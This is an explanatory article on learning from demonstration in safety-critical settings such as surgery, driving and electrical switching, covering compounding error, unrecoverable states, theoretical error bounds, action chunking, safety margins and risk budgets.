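# Learning from demonstration when the demonstrator cannot be allowed to fail

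## Learning from demonstration, and why some systems cannot tolerate a failure

Learning from demonstration trains a machine, called the learner, to do a task from recordings of a demonstrator that already does it well. The demonstrator is usually a person, such as a driver or a surgeon working through a robot, but it can also be a control program that engineers already trust. Researchers more often call this method imitation learning, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists apprenticeship learning as another name.

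Engineers turn to demonstration when the alternatives are worse. One alternative is to write out the right action for every situation, which is impractical for many tasks. Another is to define a numerical reward and let the machine find good behaviour by trial and error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that good rewards are hard to design, that a machine can exploit a badly chosen one, and that trial and error can be costly or unsafe. Demonstration therefore looks most attractive where experiments are dangerous, but it does not remove the danger, because somebody still has to produce the data on a real system or a realistic substitute.

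The state, written x, is everything that matters for the next decision. For a car, this means its position and speed and those of the road users around it. The action, u, is the command, such as a steering angle or a brake pressure. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, so u = π(x). A rollout is one run, real or simulated, in which a policy controls the system.

The simplest training method is behaviour cloning. The engineer cuts the recordings into n pairs (x₁, u₁), …, (xₙ, uₙ), each holding a state and the action the demonstrator took there, and treats them as a supervised-learning problem. A program that learns to name objects from labelled photographs works the same way; here the state takes the place of the photograph and the action that of the label. The engineer picks a family of functions with adjustable parameters θ, often a neural network, and a loss that measures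 the gap between the learner's action and the demonstrator's. A computer then adjusts θ to make the loss small. With squared error the loss is

loss(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖π(xᵢ; θ) − uᵢ‖²

This calculation runs on stored data, away from the machine, so it cannot hurt anyone. The danger begins with the first rollout. A small copying mistake carries the learner slightly off the demonstrator's path, into states where it has fewer examples and so tends to make a larger mistake. This growth is called compounding error, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) attributes it to states that the demonstrator rarely or never visited.

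The natural solution is to collect more data from those states, but that requires someone to bring the system closer to failure than a competent demonstrator normally would. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be.

### What makes a failure intolerable

In many laboratories, a robot's failure does little harm. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the running example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. Its gripper closes without securing the cup. They acknowledge that real attempts use up time, equipment and human effort, and that a failed one may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan. Still, if the cup breaks, someone can clean up and replace it, and the next attempt starts from much the same place as the last. The recording of the drop may even be useful.

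A system may be unable to tolerate failure for four reasons. A failure may injure people. It may be irreversible. There may be only one system, with no spare. The law or a professional duty may forbid risking a failure for the sake of data, however useful the data would be. Serious cases usually combine several of these reasons.

Surgeons sometimes injure the bile duct when removing a gallbladder through small incisions, guided by a camera. *Management of Iatrogenic Bile-Duct Injury After Cholecystectomy, 1995–2025*, a systematic review, puts the rate at 0.1% to 1.3% of these operations and points to limited depth of view and misidentified anatomy. If the surgeon cuts through the duct or destroys part of it, the patient needs complex reconstruction, most commonly joining the remaining duct to a loop of bowel. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* lists lifelong illness and repeated interventions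 among the consequences. A second operation repairs what it can, but it does not restore the starting conditions the way replacing a broken cup does.

Testing a car on public roads can harm people who had no part in the experiment. On 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed a distracted operator first, and then the company's poor safety culture and the state's weak oversight of testing. It recommended, among other things, that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing crashes and operator inattention before they test.

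Electrical switching is the opening and closing of the devices that connect and isolate parts of a power network, often close to live conductors. In September 2011 a technician in Arizona opened a switch that was still carrying current, and a 500-kilovolt transmission line disconnected. Eleven minutes later about 2.7 million customers in the United States and Mexico had no power. In their report, the US energy regulator and the body that sets grid reliability standards described the loss of the line as the trigger but not the sole cause (FERC and NERC, 2012). Operators should have been running the network so that it could survive the loss of any one line, and this same line had disconnected two months earlier without causing a cascade. This is a problem for anyone planning to collect data, because the harm from a mistake on a shared network depends on the condition of equipment hundreds of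 kilometres away, which the person at the switch cannot see.

### The failure set and the unrecoverable state

To keep a machine away from such outcomes, an engineer first has to specify them, usually as a failure set, the states that the system must never reach. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) defines this set as the states x with l(x) ≤ 0, where l is a function that the engineer chooses. For a moving robot, l(x) might be the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive in free space, zero at the obstacle's surface and negative inside it. For a transformer, l(x) could be how far the present load is below the level at which protective relays disconnect the transformer.

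The right function depends on the task. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that had to press one switch without touching the identical one beside it. Touching the second switch was a failure, so the forbidden region changed whenever the operator chose a different target. The function also depends on accurate perception. A surgeon who mistakes one duct for another may judge the instrument's distance precisely, but measure it from the wrong structure.

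Staying outside the failure set at this moment is not enough, because momentum can settle the matter early. Take a car travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that fills the road, with brakes that can slow it by a = 8 m/s². It needs

v² / (2a) = 400 / 16 = 25 m

to stop. Suppose the driver brakes fully at 24 m. The car reaches the obstacle two seconds later, still moving at 4 m/s. For those two seconds l(x) is positive and nothing has gone wrong that a bystander could point to, yet no braking can prevent the collision. This is an unrecoverable state: a state outside the failure set from which no available action can any longer prevent failure. The distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 m/s the car would need 100 m.

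Robotics has long had names for this. *Inevitable collision states* defined these as states from which the system will eventually hit a fixed or moving obstacle, whatever path it takes. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) uses the other common term and counts the obstacle itself as part of the region. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that tests how driving models respond to sudden hazards, applies the idea by labeling a collision unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the car's recorded path would prevent it. With a look-ahead time of half a second, the collision was unavoidable in 22% of the cases in one of its data sets and 28% in the other, but in none at the longer look-ahead times.

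The Tempe crash shows why the word "available" matters in the definition. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's log, the car was then travelling at about 19 m/s, roughly 22 m from the point of impact. The designers had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 27 m, so the state was unrecoverable for the software. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m. In theory, a driver who braked fully at that instant could just have stopped in time, but a reaction time of a fifth of a second would have used up the margin.

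Steering complicates this further, since a car that cannot stop may still be able to swerve. LaValle considered the exact region too complicated to compute in practice. Current methods can approximate it for small models, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state. For a car described by three numbers, Qiu and colleagues used a grid with 101 points in each direction, or about a million points in total. Six numbers at the same resolution would need about a trillion. They also used a stricter test than the one above, counting a state as unsafe if a worst-case disturbance, such as a run of badly timed steering errors, could force a failure whatever the controller did. This makes the unsafe set larger, and arguably more useful for a learner that is bound to make errors.

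### Two ways to fail while collecting data

During collection a failure can come from two different hands, and the remedies differ.

The first failure is the demonstrator's own. The Arizona technician had switched this kind of equipment about a dozen times. He had a written sequence, and he had repeated steps 6 to 16 back to the control-room operator before starting. He completed step 6 correctly. Then, while arranging help for a later stage, he wrote the completion time on the line for step 8, and when he looked back at the sheet he continued from step 9. Step 8 would have diverted the current away from the switch he was about to open. The switch arced as he cranked it open, and he could not get it to close again. By then the state was probably unrecoverable. He kept opening the switch in the hope of breaking the arc, until the arcs on two of the line's three conductors met and the protection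 system cut the line off.

Skilled people sometimes fail, whether or not anyone is collecting data. If surgeons injure the bile duct in 0.1% to 1.3% of gallbladder removals, a thousand recorded operations would contain between one and thirteen such injuries on average. Recording does not raise the failure rate if it leaves the work unchanged, but it may raise it a lot if the demonstrator has to use an unfamiliar remote-control rig. In a simulated button-pressing task, Liu and colleagues found that plain remote operation ended safely in only five of nine trials. Nine trials are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but they show that remote operators can fail.

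The second kind of failure is the learner's, and it arises only when someone gives the learner control to gather more data. In DAgger, a widely used method that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the learner runs its own policy, the demonstrator labels each state the learner visited with the correct action, and the engineer retrains the policy on the enlarged data set. Giving the learner control is useful because it produces examples from exactly the states the learner drifts into, but it also lets a half-trained policy operate the system.

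The usual safeguard is a person who watches and can take over. The Tempe test relied on the same safeguard, although it was testing software under development rather than learning by imitation. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to act, but didn't alert her that it was doing so. She was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people supervising a machine that mostly works become less attentive. Relying on a person to take over therefore means relying on human attention when it is least reliable.

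The learner can also injure its supervisor without a collision. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reported that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres had injured test drivers in Waymo and Zoox cars, some of whom needed months away from work.

### Who holds control

Methods of collecting data differ mainly in whose commands reach the machine. In passive recording, the demonstrator has sole control and the equipment only logs what happens, so the learner cannot cause a failure.

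In filtered demonstration, the demonstrator issues every command, but software called a safety filter checks each one before it reaches the machine and changes it as little as possible when it would lead towards failure. Liu and colleagues built such a filter for remote operation, with no learner involved. In simulation, it raised safe completions from five out of nine to nine out of nine. On a real humanoid robot, the operator worked the intended switch in ten of twelve attempts and never set off the neighbouring one.

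Disturbed demonstration deliberately makes the demonstrator's job harder. At each step, the algorithm of Qiu and colleagues computes a push d(x) towards the failure set. The machine executes the sum of the demonstrator's action and the push, but the data set records only the demonstrator's action. The learner therefore gets examples of how an expert responds near danger without learning to copy the push that led there. The demonstrator has only partial control, and a larger push leaves them with less.

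In a supervised rollout, the learner is in control until the expert takes over, and the expert's actions then become new training data. The person decides when control changes hands in a human-gated scheme, while in a robot-gated scheme the robot triggers the change, for example when its confidence in its own action falls below a threshold. In both schemes, the expert has to take over while the state is still recoverable. In Tempe, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 m from the point of impact and moving at 20 m/s. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² would have taken 25 m, which left a little under two and a half seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking.

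## What demonstrations without failures leave out

Passive recording is safe but yields less information. A careful demonstrator stays well away from failure, so the recordings cover only a narrow range of situations. The learner's errors compound and soon lead it into situations the recordings don't cover.

### How safety changes the recordings

Suppose one team records the cup-washing robot from the previous section, where a failure breaks a cup, and another records gallbladder operations. Only the first team can let failures happen in order to record them.

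| | A failure is affordable | A failure is not affordable |
|---|---|---|
| States near the limits | The demonstrator can go there on purpose | Rare, because the demonstrator keeps a margin |
| Recoveries | Someone can set up a bad state and record the way back | Only those that ordinary work happens to need |
| Failures | Available, if anybody keeps the recordings | None, apart from accidents |
| Style | As fast as the operator can manage | Cautious, and perhaps not the best way to do the task |

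The middle column describes what a team could do, but teams often do less. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the data behind robots that handle objects, found that most data sets are strongly biased towards success and that researchers frequently throw away failed and near-failed runs. Unlike a surgical team, a laboratory can go back and record more failures.

Recording recoveries takes a lot of work even where failures are allowed. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), each one requires someone to stage a failure state, check that it is valid, steer the robot out of it by remote control and reset the hardware. Nobody can stage a failure on a patient or a live switchboard. Recording more ordinary work does not supply the missing recoveries. *RaC* (2025) argues that adding complete expert demonstrations mostly provides more good trajectories and leaves states off the usual path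 thinly covered.

Missing recoveries matter more in some cases than in others. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry for simulated housework, where many attempts ended after a single failed grasp and the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries. The team generated recoveries by restarting the simulator from saved moments in failed rollouts. This raised the success rate on one task, turning on a radio, from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. As the main training run continued, however, the policy closed most of the gap without the extra data. The team could discover this because failing in a simulator does no harm.

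Policies also inherit the demonstrator's pace and often run slower than they need to, according to *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026). In one large collection, the fastest episodes had 1.5 times the overall pace, but a policy trained on those alone ran only 1.07 times faster than one trained on everything. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) attributes the slow demonstrations to remote-control equipment, which gives operators a partly blocked view and no sense of touch. Neither paper studied safety rules, but an instruction to keep clear of a duct or a conductor would plausibly slow demonstrators too.

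### The classical bound

The early guarantees for behaviour cloning counted mistakes. Let a task last H steps, a number called the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Write J for the expected total cost, and suppose that in the states the demonstrator visits, the learner picks a different action with probability ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated a bound from earlier work by two of them:

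J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + H²ε

The bound grows with the square of H because one mistake can make every later step go wrong. The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most about ε. After that mistake, the learner may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. Adding up ε × H for a mistake at the first step, ε × (H − 1) for one at the second, and so on, gives roughly H²ε/2, which is within the bound. With ε = 0.001, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps it allows 1,000 units, as much as if every step went wrong. Some tasks show this quadratic growth, so no bound that grows more slowly holds for all tasks.

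Ross and colleagues also gave a smaller bound, cHε, where c is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. This bound requires ε to be small in the states the learner itself reaches, which is why their method, DAgger, collects labels there. If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, c is small and the bound grows in proportion to H. But a wrong action that leads into an unrecoverable state can add cost at every remaining step, in which case c approaches H and the bound grows with H² again.

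The quadratic bound depends partly on how the engineer trains the policy. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability. If the policies the learner can choose from include the demonstrator's own, the total reward stays within a fixed range, and the demonstrator follows one fixed rule throughout, the number of recordings needed does not depend on the horizon.

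The bounds above are useful for tasks with a short list of possible actions, such as choosing the next word or a move in chess, but not for continuous actions such as steering. A learner whose steering is off by a hundredth of a degree at every step never matches the demonstrator's action, so ε equals 1 and the bounds are useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner given N exact samples of a gradually varying function can reduce its error to about 1/N but, in the worst case, still miss the exact value everywhere outside those samples. With continuous actions, performance therefore depends on how large the mistakes are and whether the system amplifies them.

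### A correction that the recordings never show

A tool is meant to follow a line, and x is its offset from that line. At each step

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

so if nobody acts, the offset grows by a fifth. The demonstrator is very good and holds x at zero. Every recorded pair is therefore the same: offset zero, action zero.

The demonstrator presumably has some rule for correcting an offset, say u = −kx. Under that rule, each step multiplies the offset by 1.2 − k, so any gain k between 0.2 and 2.2 brings the tool back. The recordings give no information about k, because at x = 0 every gain produces the same action, including k = 0, which makes no correction.

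If the learner starts 1 mm off the line and applies no correction, the offset after 40 steps is 1.2⁴⁰ ≈ 1,470 mm, or about 1.47 m. With k = 0.1 it grows to 45 mm, and with k = 0.3 it shrinks to 0.015 mm. With k = 2.4 the learner over-corrects, and the tool swings from side to side until it is again 1.47 m from the line. All four policies have a training loss of exactly zero, and more recordings of the same flawless work, however many, would not distinguish them, but one recording of the demonstrator bringing the tool back from 1 mm off the line would.

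Because the demonstrator is skilled enough to stay on course, the demonstrations don't show how to get back on course after an error. A less skilled demonstrator would have drifted occasionally and shown the correction.

### Exponential growth in a system that settles by itself

In this example the damage comes from the system, which enlarges any uncorrected offset. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that even a system that settles down when left alone is not always safe to imitate.

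In their setting, the state x and action u determine the next state through x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and the learner does not know f. It receives N recordings, each H steps long, from a demonstrator whose action is a smooth function of the state, and then has no further contact with the demonstrator or the system. They compare copying error with execution error. Copying error is the gap between the learner's action and the demonstrator's in the states the demonstrator visits. Execution error is the extra cost when the learner runs the system itself.

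They require the system to be exponentially stable. Take two runs, one with states x and actions u, the other with states x′ and actions u′. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

where k runs from 1 to t. The first term on the right is the effect of starting in different places, the second the effect of acting differently, and both fade by the factor ρ at each step. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, only 1.5% of an initial gap is left after 40 steps. The condition has to hold for the system alone and also for the system under the demonstrator's control, so these are about as benign as systems get.

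The lower bound concerns what they call simple policies. A simple policy looks only at the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness in it is the same everywhere. An ordinary smooth neural network trained with squared error fits the description. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of stable systems in which a learner can bring the copying error down to about δ = N^(−s/k), where k is the number of dimensions in the function it has to fit and s measures how smooth that function is. Yet for every method that produces simple policies, at least one system in the family gives an execution error of at least

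C₂ · min{1.05ᴴδ, 1/(ML²)}

where C₂ is a constant and L and M limit how steeply and how sharply the policy may vary. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If the copying error falls in proportion to 1/N, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 means collecting about 130 times as many recordings to stay in the same place.

The bound applies to any training method that outputs a simple policy, including methods that infer the demonstrator's goals and even those that receive the cost function in advance.

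### Two systems that look the same

The core of the proof is a pair of small systems. Each has two coordinates, p and q, and two actions, u₁ and u₂. For one choice of the constants in the paper, the first coordinate evolves as follows:

System 1: p(t+1) = 1.5p(t) + 0.75q(t) + u₁(t)

System 2: p(t+1) = −0.875p(t) + 0.75q(t) + u₁(t)

Both systems return to zero if left alone. In system 1 this happens only because q reacts to p and pulls it back.

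All the recordings from this part of the state space start with p = 0. In both systems the demonstrator responds to q with u₁ = −0.75q, which keeps p at zero, so the two sets of recordings are identical. The learner copies this response, but it must also have some response to p, say u₁ = ap, and the data do not determine a.

Once the learner has copied the response to q, q no longer affects p. Each step now multiplies p by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. For p to shrink, a has to lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. These ranges do not overlap. The best single value of a still lets p grow by almost 19% per step in both systems, which is a factor of nearly a thousand over 40 steps. Doing nothing would have been safe in either system, but it would not have been imitation.

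Something must also first move the learner away from p = 0. The full construction does this with a second region, where the demonstrator's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. The learner's small error there becomes the initial offset in p.

When Simchowitz and colleagues ran standard methods on the full system, behaviour cloning's rollouts got worse during training while its error on held-out recordings fell. An engineer tracking that error, which is the usual measure, would have seen steady improvement. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped their effects.

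The argument depends on the learner not knowing the system f. An engineer with a reliable model of f could reject any policy that fails to stabilise it, so errors would not compound, although finding a stabilising policy may take a lot of computing. Such a model is realistic for a robot arm in free space, but soft tissue is much harder to model.

### Unstable systems, and the value of spread

With the stable family, more complicated policies can avoid this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional system, much like the tool above, where the learner is given the strength of the drift but not its direction. A learner that alternates between the two possible corrections applies the right one within two steps. If the wrong correction comes first, a drift factor of 1.2 turns a 1 mm offset into 2.4 mm before the right correction brings it to zero. A learner with memory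 can do something similar by inferring the system's behaviour from its own last few steps. Both methods need the error to happen on the real machine first, which may be unacceptable a few millimetres from a live conductor.

A further theorem covers systems that are unstable without control. The demonstrator still keeps them under control, and the copying error can still be as small as δ. But for every learning method, even one whose policies use memory, randomness or abrupt switches, some system in the family gives an execution error of at least a constant times min{2ᴴδ, 1}, where H is the number of steps. At 20 steps, 2ᴴ is about a million.

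The theorem requires a state with enough dimensions, roughly so that the learner cannot try every possible correction in time. As stated, it holds for horizons up to ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of dimensions, so a task of 40 steps needs at least 36 dimensions. The joint angles and speeds of a seven-joint arm make only 14, enough for the theorem to cover tasks of at most two steps. The one-dimensional tool therefore illustrates missing information but does not prove the general result.

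The same paper contains a positive result that may be its most useful part for safety-critical work. Suppose the demonstrator stabilises the system, both policies are smooth, and the demonstrator's states at each step after the first vary in every direction, with a probability density that changes gradually and has little weight near its edges. Then, once the copying error is small enough, the execution error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H, even if the system is unstable by itself.

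This result requires variation around the normal path, so that the recordings show how the demonstrator responds to small deviations in each direction, but it doesn't require a recording of a failure. For the tool, offsets of a millimetre or two would be enough. Whether an engineer can get this variation safely depends on how far the normal path lies from the failure set, and a demonstrator told to be as steady as possible will supply very little of it. One way to add it is to introduce deliberate disturbances, for which Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) also proved a guarantee in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

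### What action chunking can repair

When no more demonstrations can be recorded, the engineer can still change how the learner uses the existing ones. In action chunking, the policy observes the state once and outputs the next ℓ actions, which the machine carries out without observing the state again. Acting without feedback can help because, in the pair of systems above, feedback through a faulty policy made the error grow.

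Zhang and colleagues proved that chunking can stop this growth without changing the data. Under their conditions, the squared deviation from the demonstrator's path, summed over the run, is at most a constant times the squared copying error, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The system has to be exponentially stable by itself, and the learned policy has to be stable on the model of the system it was built around, though that model need not be accurate. The chunks also have to be long enough, with a minimum length proportional to 1/log(1/ρ), where ρ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after each step. A system that loses 1% of a deviation per step therefore needs chunks about ten times as long as one that loses 10%.

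Suppose, for example, that the true system is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t), which settles by itself. The demonstrator again holds x at zero, and the learner has picked up the bad rule u = 0.4x, which fits the recordings perfectly. If the learner chooses a new action at every step, the offset is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 each time, and 1 mm again becomes 1.47 m in 40 steps. Now suppose the learner plans in chunks of ten steps, using a wrong model in which the offset halves at each step. From 1 mm it plans the actions 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, halving each time. The real offset goes to 1.2 mm, 1.16, 1.03 and 0.87, and after ten steps it is 0.25 mm. Four such chunks bring it down to about 0.004 mm, because the planned actions shrink towards zero and the system then settles by itself. Chunks of three steps or fewer would have failed, because the offset would still have been above 1 mm when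 the learner next measured it.

The original tool's offset grows by a fifth per step, so if the learner plans no correction, a ten-step chunk turns a 1 mm offset into 6.2 mm. When the learner next observes the offset, it still has not learned the right correction.

Zhang and colleagues found in simulation that chunking can help or hurt. On a task where a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, but predicting long chunks and executing only the first action did not help as much. On a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, they called the effect of chunking "disastrous". The arm benefits because its learner outputs target positions, and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each target and corrects small disturbances. A car on a road has no equivalent controller, so it leaves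 the lane if its wheels point one degree off centre.

The theory probably does not explain everything that chunking does in practice. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested the stability condition on twelve simulated handling tasks by slightly altering one action and replaying the rest of the recording. Depending on the task, the deviation clearly shrank over the next 24 steps in at most 5.5% of the demonstrators' states and clearly grew in 3% to 31%. In most of the others, it changed too little to classify. The deviation also rarely shrank when the trained policy received a new observation at every step.

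Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, offer a different explanation. They built policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an older observation, from when the learner had drifted less. On 90 simulated tasks, ordinary one-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked ones 89.2% and delayed ones 94.0%. On the tool-hanging task, though, the delayed policy succeeded only 51.6% of the time, against 75.2% for chunking, so delay cannot fully explain chunking's advantage. Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of the difference to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier moments.

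While the machine carries out a chunk of actions, it does not respond to new observations. At ten actions per second, a ten-action chunk lasts one second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m. A team that relies on chunking on a public road or near a patient needs a separate system that monitors the surroundings and can interrupt the chunk.

### How far the theorems reach

A lower bound of this kind means that for every learning method there is some system on which it does badly. It doesn't imply that a method does badly on most systems, or on the one an engineer cares about. The factors 1.05 and 2 apply to the constructed families and are not measurements of any real machine.

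There is evidence that errors grow more slowly than exponentially in many tasks. Foster and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, and found that its shortfall against the demonstrator did not grow with the length of the task. Lazzati and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound of their own, but noted that when each command is a position and the robot simply moves there, the shortfall is guaranteed to grow no faster than quadratically.

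In a laboratory, an engineer can test the policy by running it and counting failures. Where failures are intolerable, that test is not available. The recordings cannot replace it, because the harmless system and the dangerous one in the proof produce the same data. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a trusted model of the system, a substitute on which the learner may fail, or more varied recordings.

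*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) points out that disturbances and errors in the engineer's model also carry a system away from the recorded states, even if the learner copies the demonstrator exactly. Suppose the tool's demonstrator used a gain of 0.3 and the learner has somehow copied it, but a heavier load then raises the system's own growth factor from 1.2 to 1.5. The offset is now multiplied by 1.2 at each step, and the same 1 mm error again grows to 1.47 m. A human demonstrator would probably have noticed the load and corrected harder, but no recording made with the lighter load could have shown that.

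## Setting the limits and the risk budget before collection

Filling the gaps in failure-free data means recording more varied work, some of it closer to the failure set. Before the first recording, the team has to decide how close demonstrations may come to that set, how much total risk it will accept, who may demonstrate and what will make everyone stop. These decisions are easier to make well in advance, when nobody is tired or behind schedule.

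### From hazards to measurable limits

The team starts by listing the ways a session could cause serious harm. For each one, it needs a quantity its equipment can measure and a limit on that quantity.

| Hazard | Quantity to limit | What could make the measurement wrong | A safe way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instrument injures the bile duct | Distance from the tip to the duct, and force on the tissue | Misidentified anatomy, moving tissue | Withdraw the instrument |
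| A car hits a pedestrian | Distance to the pedestrian, minus the stopping distance | Late detection, a wet road | Brake to a halt, away from traffic if possible |
| A worker opens a switch under too much current | Current through the switch | A faulty meter, or a reading from the wrong switch | Leave the switch closed |

The last column needs as much thought as the others, because stopping safely does not always mean freezing. The California DMV's rules for self-driving test cars, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A switch partway through opening under load has no such state, as the Arizona technician discovered, so the check has to come before the switch moves. The limit for that row comes from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. Its *Electric power generation, transmission, and distribution*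 requires employers to make sure that any device a worker uses to open a circuit under load is designed to interrupt the current involved.

Some hazards come from doing steps in the wrong order, which no distance sensor would catch. Liu and colleagues describe one utility's procedure, in which the worker carries the written steps, checks the device's nameplate and location, rechecks the sequence, operates the device and then confirms that it has moved.

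### How much margin to add

Sensors are imprecise and machines respond late, so the working limit has to sit some way outside the true one. For a tool moving at speed v towards something it must not touch, a simple estimate is

margin = e + vT + v²/(2a)

where e is the error in the measured position, T is the delay before braking begins and a is the deceleration. With e = 5 mm, v = 100 mm/s, T = 0.2 s and a = 1,000 mm/s², the margin is 5 + 20 + 5 = 30 mm. At half the speed it is about 16 mm, so a speed limit is often the cheapest way to work closer to something.

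The team should measure T on the whole system, from command to motion. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer robotics team, 2026) reports that some filters for smoothing an operator's commands take less than 0.01 ms to compute but delay certain movements by more than 200 ms. At 100 mm/s, a 200 ms delay means 20 mm of travel, which the team would miss if it timed only the software.

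Electrical rules apply similar reasoning to people. In an appendix, OSHA (2020) calculates how close a worker may come to a 15-kilovolt line. The voltage between one conductor and the ground is 15/√3 = 8.7 kV, which peaks at 12.2 kV. Multiplying by 3 to allow for surges gives 36.7 kV, and dividing by 0.85 to allow for variation in when air breaks down gives 43.2 kV. A spark at that voltage can jump about 3.7 cm. The regulator then adds 61 cm for inadvertent movement, based on how far people travel while they notice a danger and stop, and this allowance makes up more than nine-tenths of the 65 cm total. J. J. Keller's *Machine Guarding* (2024) quotes a rule for factory presses that assumes a hand moves at 63 inches (1.6 m) per second, so a press that takes half a second to stop needs its two-hand controls more than 31.5 inches (80 cm) from the danger point.

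Liu and colleagues gave their switch-pressing robot a 5 cm margin. The commanded position never crossed it, but the arm lagged behind its commands and came as close as 49.04 mm to the wrong switch, using up less than a millimetre of the margin. However, they calculated these distances from a model built with the robot's own camera, so the distances don't account for errors in the model, which the margin also has to cover. They also found that a retreat needs its own margin. At one candidate standing position, the arm withdrew to a pose only 4.92 cm from the wrong switch. Moving the robot back about 19 cm solved this but put one of the two switches out of reach.

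### Hard limits and budgets

A hard limit is one that nobody may choose to cross, whatever the data would be worth. A budget instead caps the total cost and lets the team decide how to spend it. The usual mathematical form of a budget is the constrained Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, its actions and the probabilities of moving between states. Each step earns a reward r and incurs a separate safety cost c. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward that also satisfies

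E[ Σₜ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ B

where E means the average over many runs and B is the budget. This suits harms that are small, frequent and repairable. If each scratch on a practice panel costs 1, a budget of B = 5 per session allows five scratches on average, and the team can repaint the panel.

A limit on expected cost works badly for rare disasters. If a cut bile duct costs 1 and the budget B is 0.01, a procedure that injures one patient in a hundred satisfies the constraint. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a policy can stay within its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. Giving a cut duct a much larger cost than a scratch does not solve the problem if both share a budget. If a cut duct costs 1,000 and a scratch costs 1, a budget that allows five scratches also allows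 a 1-in-200 chance of cutting the duct, so serious harms need their own limit.

Many versions also discount later costs, multiplying them by a factor γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, a duct cut at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one cut at the start, although the harm to the patient is the same. The formula above therefore has no discount.

The two ideas coincide when the budget is zero. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines, for any budget, the set of states from which some policy can keep the future cost within it. If only the failure set incurs a cost and the budget is zero, this set contains exactly the recoverable states, those from which failure can still be avoided.

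A limit on probability lies between the two: the chance that the total cost exceeds some level ℓ must be at most ε. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) trained simulated robots under such limits and showed that the common shortcut of assuming a bell curve can badly underestimate the risk. For a walking robot with a limited battery, ℓ was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the average cost. If costs followed a bell curve, the robot would exceed ℓ in about one run in a billion, but it did so in about two in a thousand. Cantelli's inequality requires only the mean and the standard deviation. For a distribution of any shape, it limits the chance of landing at least z standard deviations above the mean to at most 1/(1 + z²). For z = 6.1 that bound is 2.6%, about 13 times the observed rate, whereas the bell curve's estimate was too low by a factor of two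 million.

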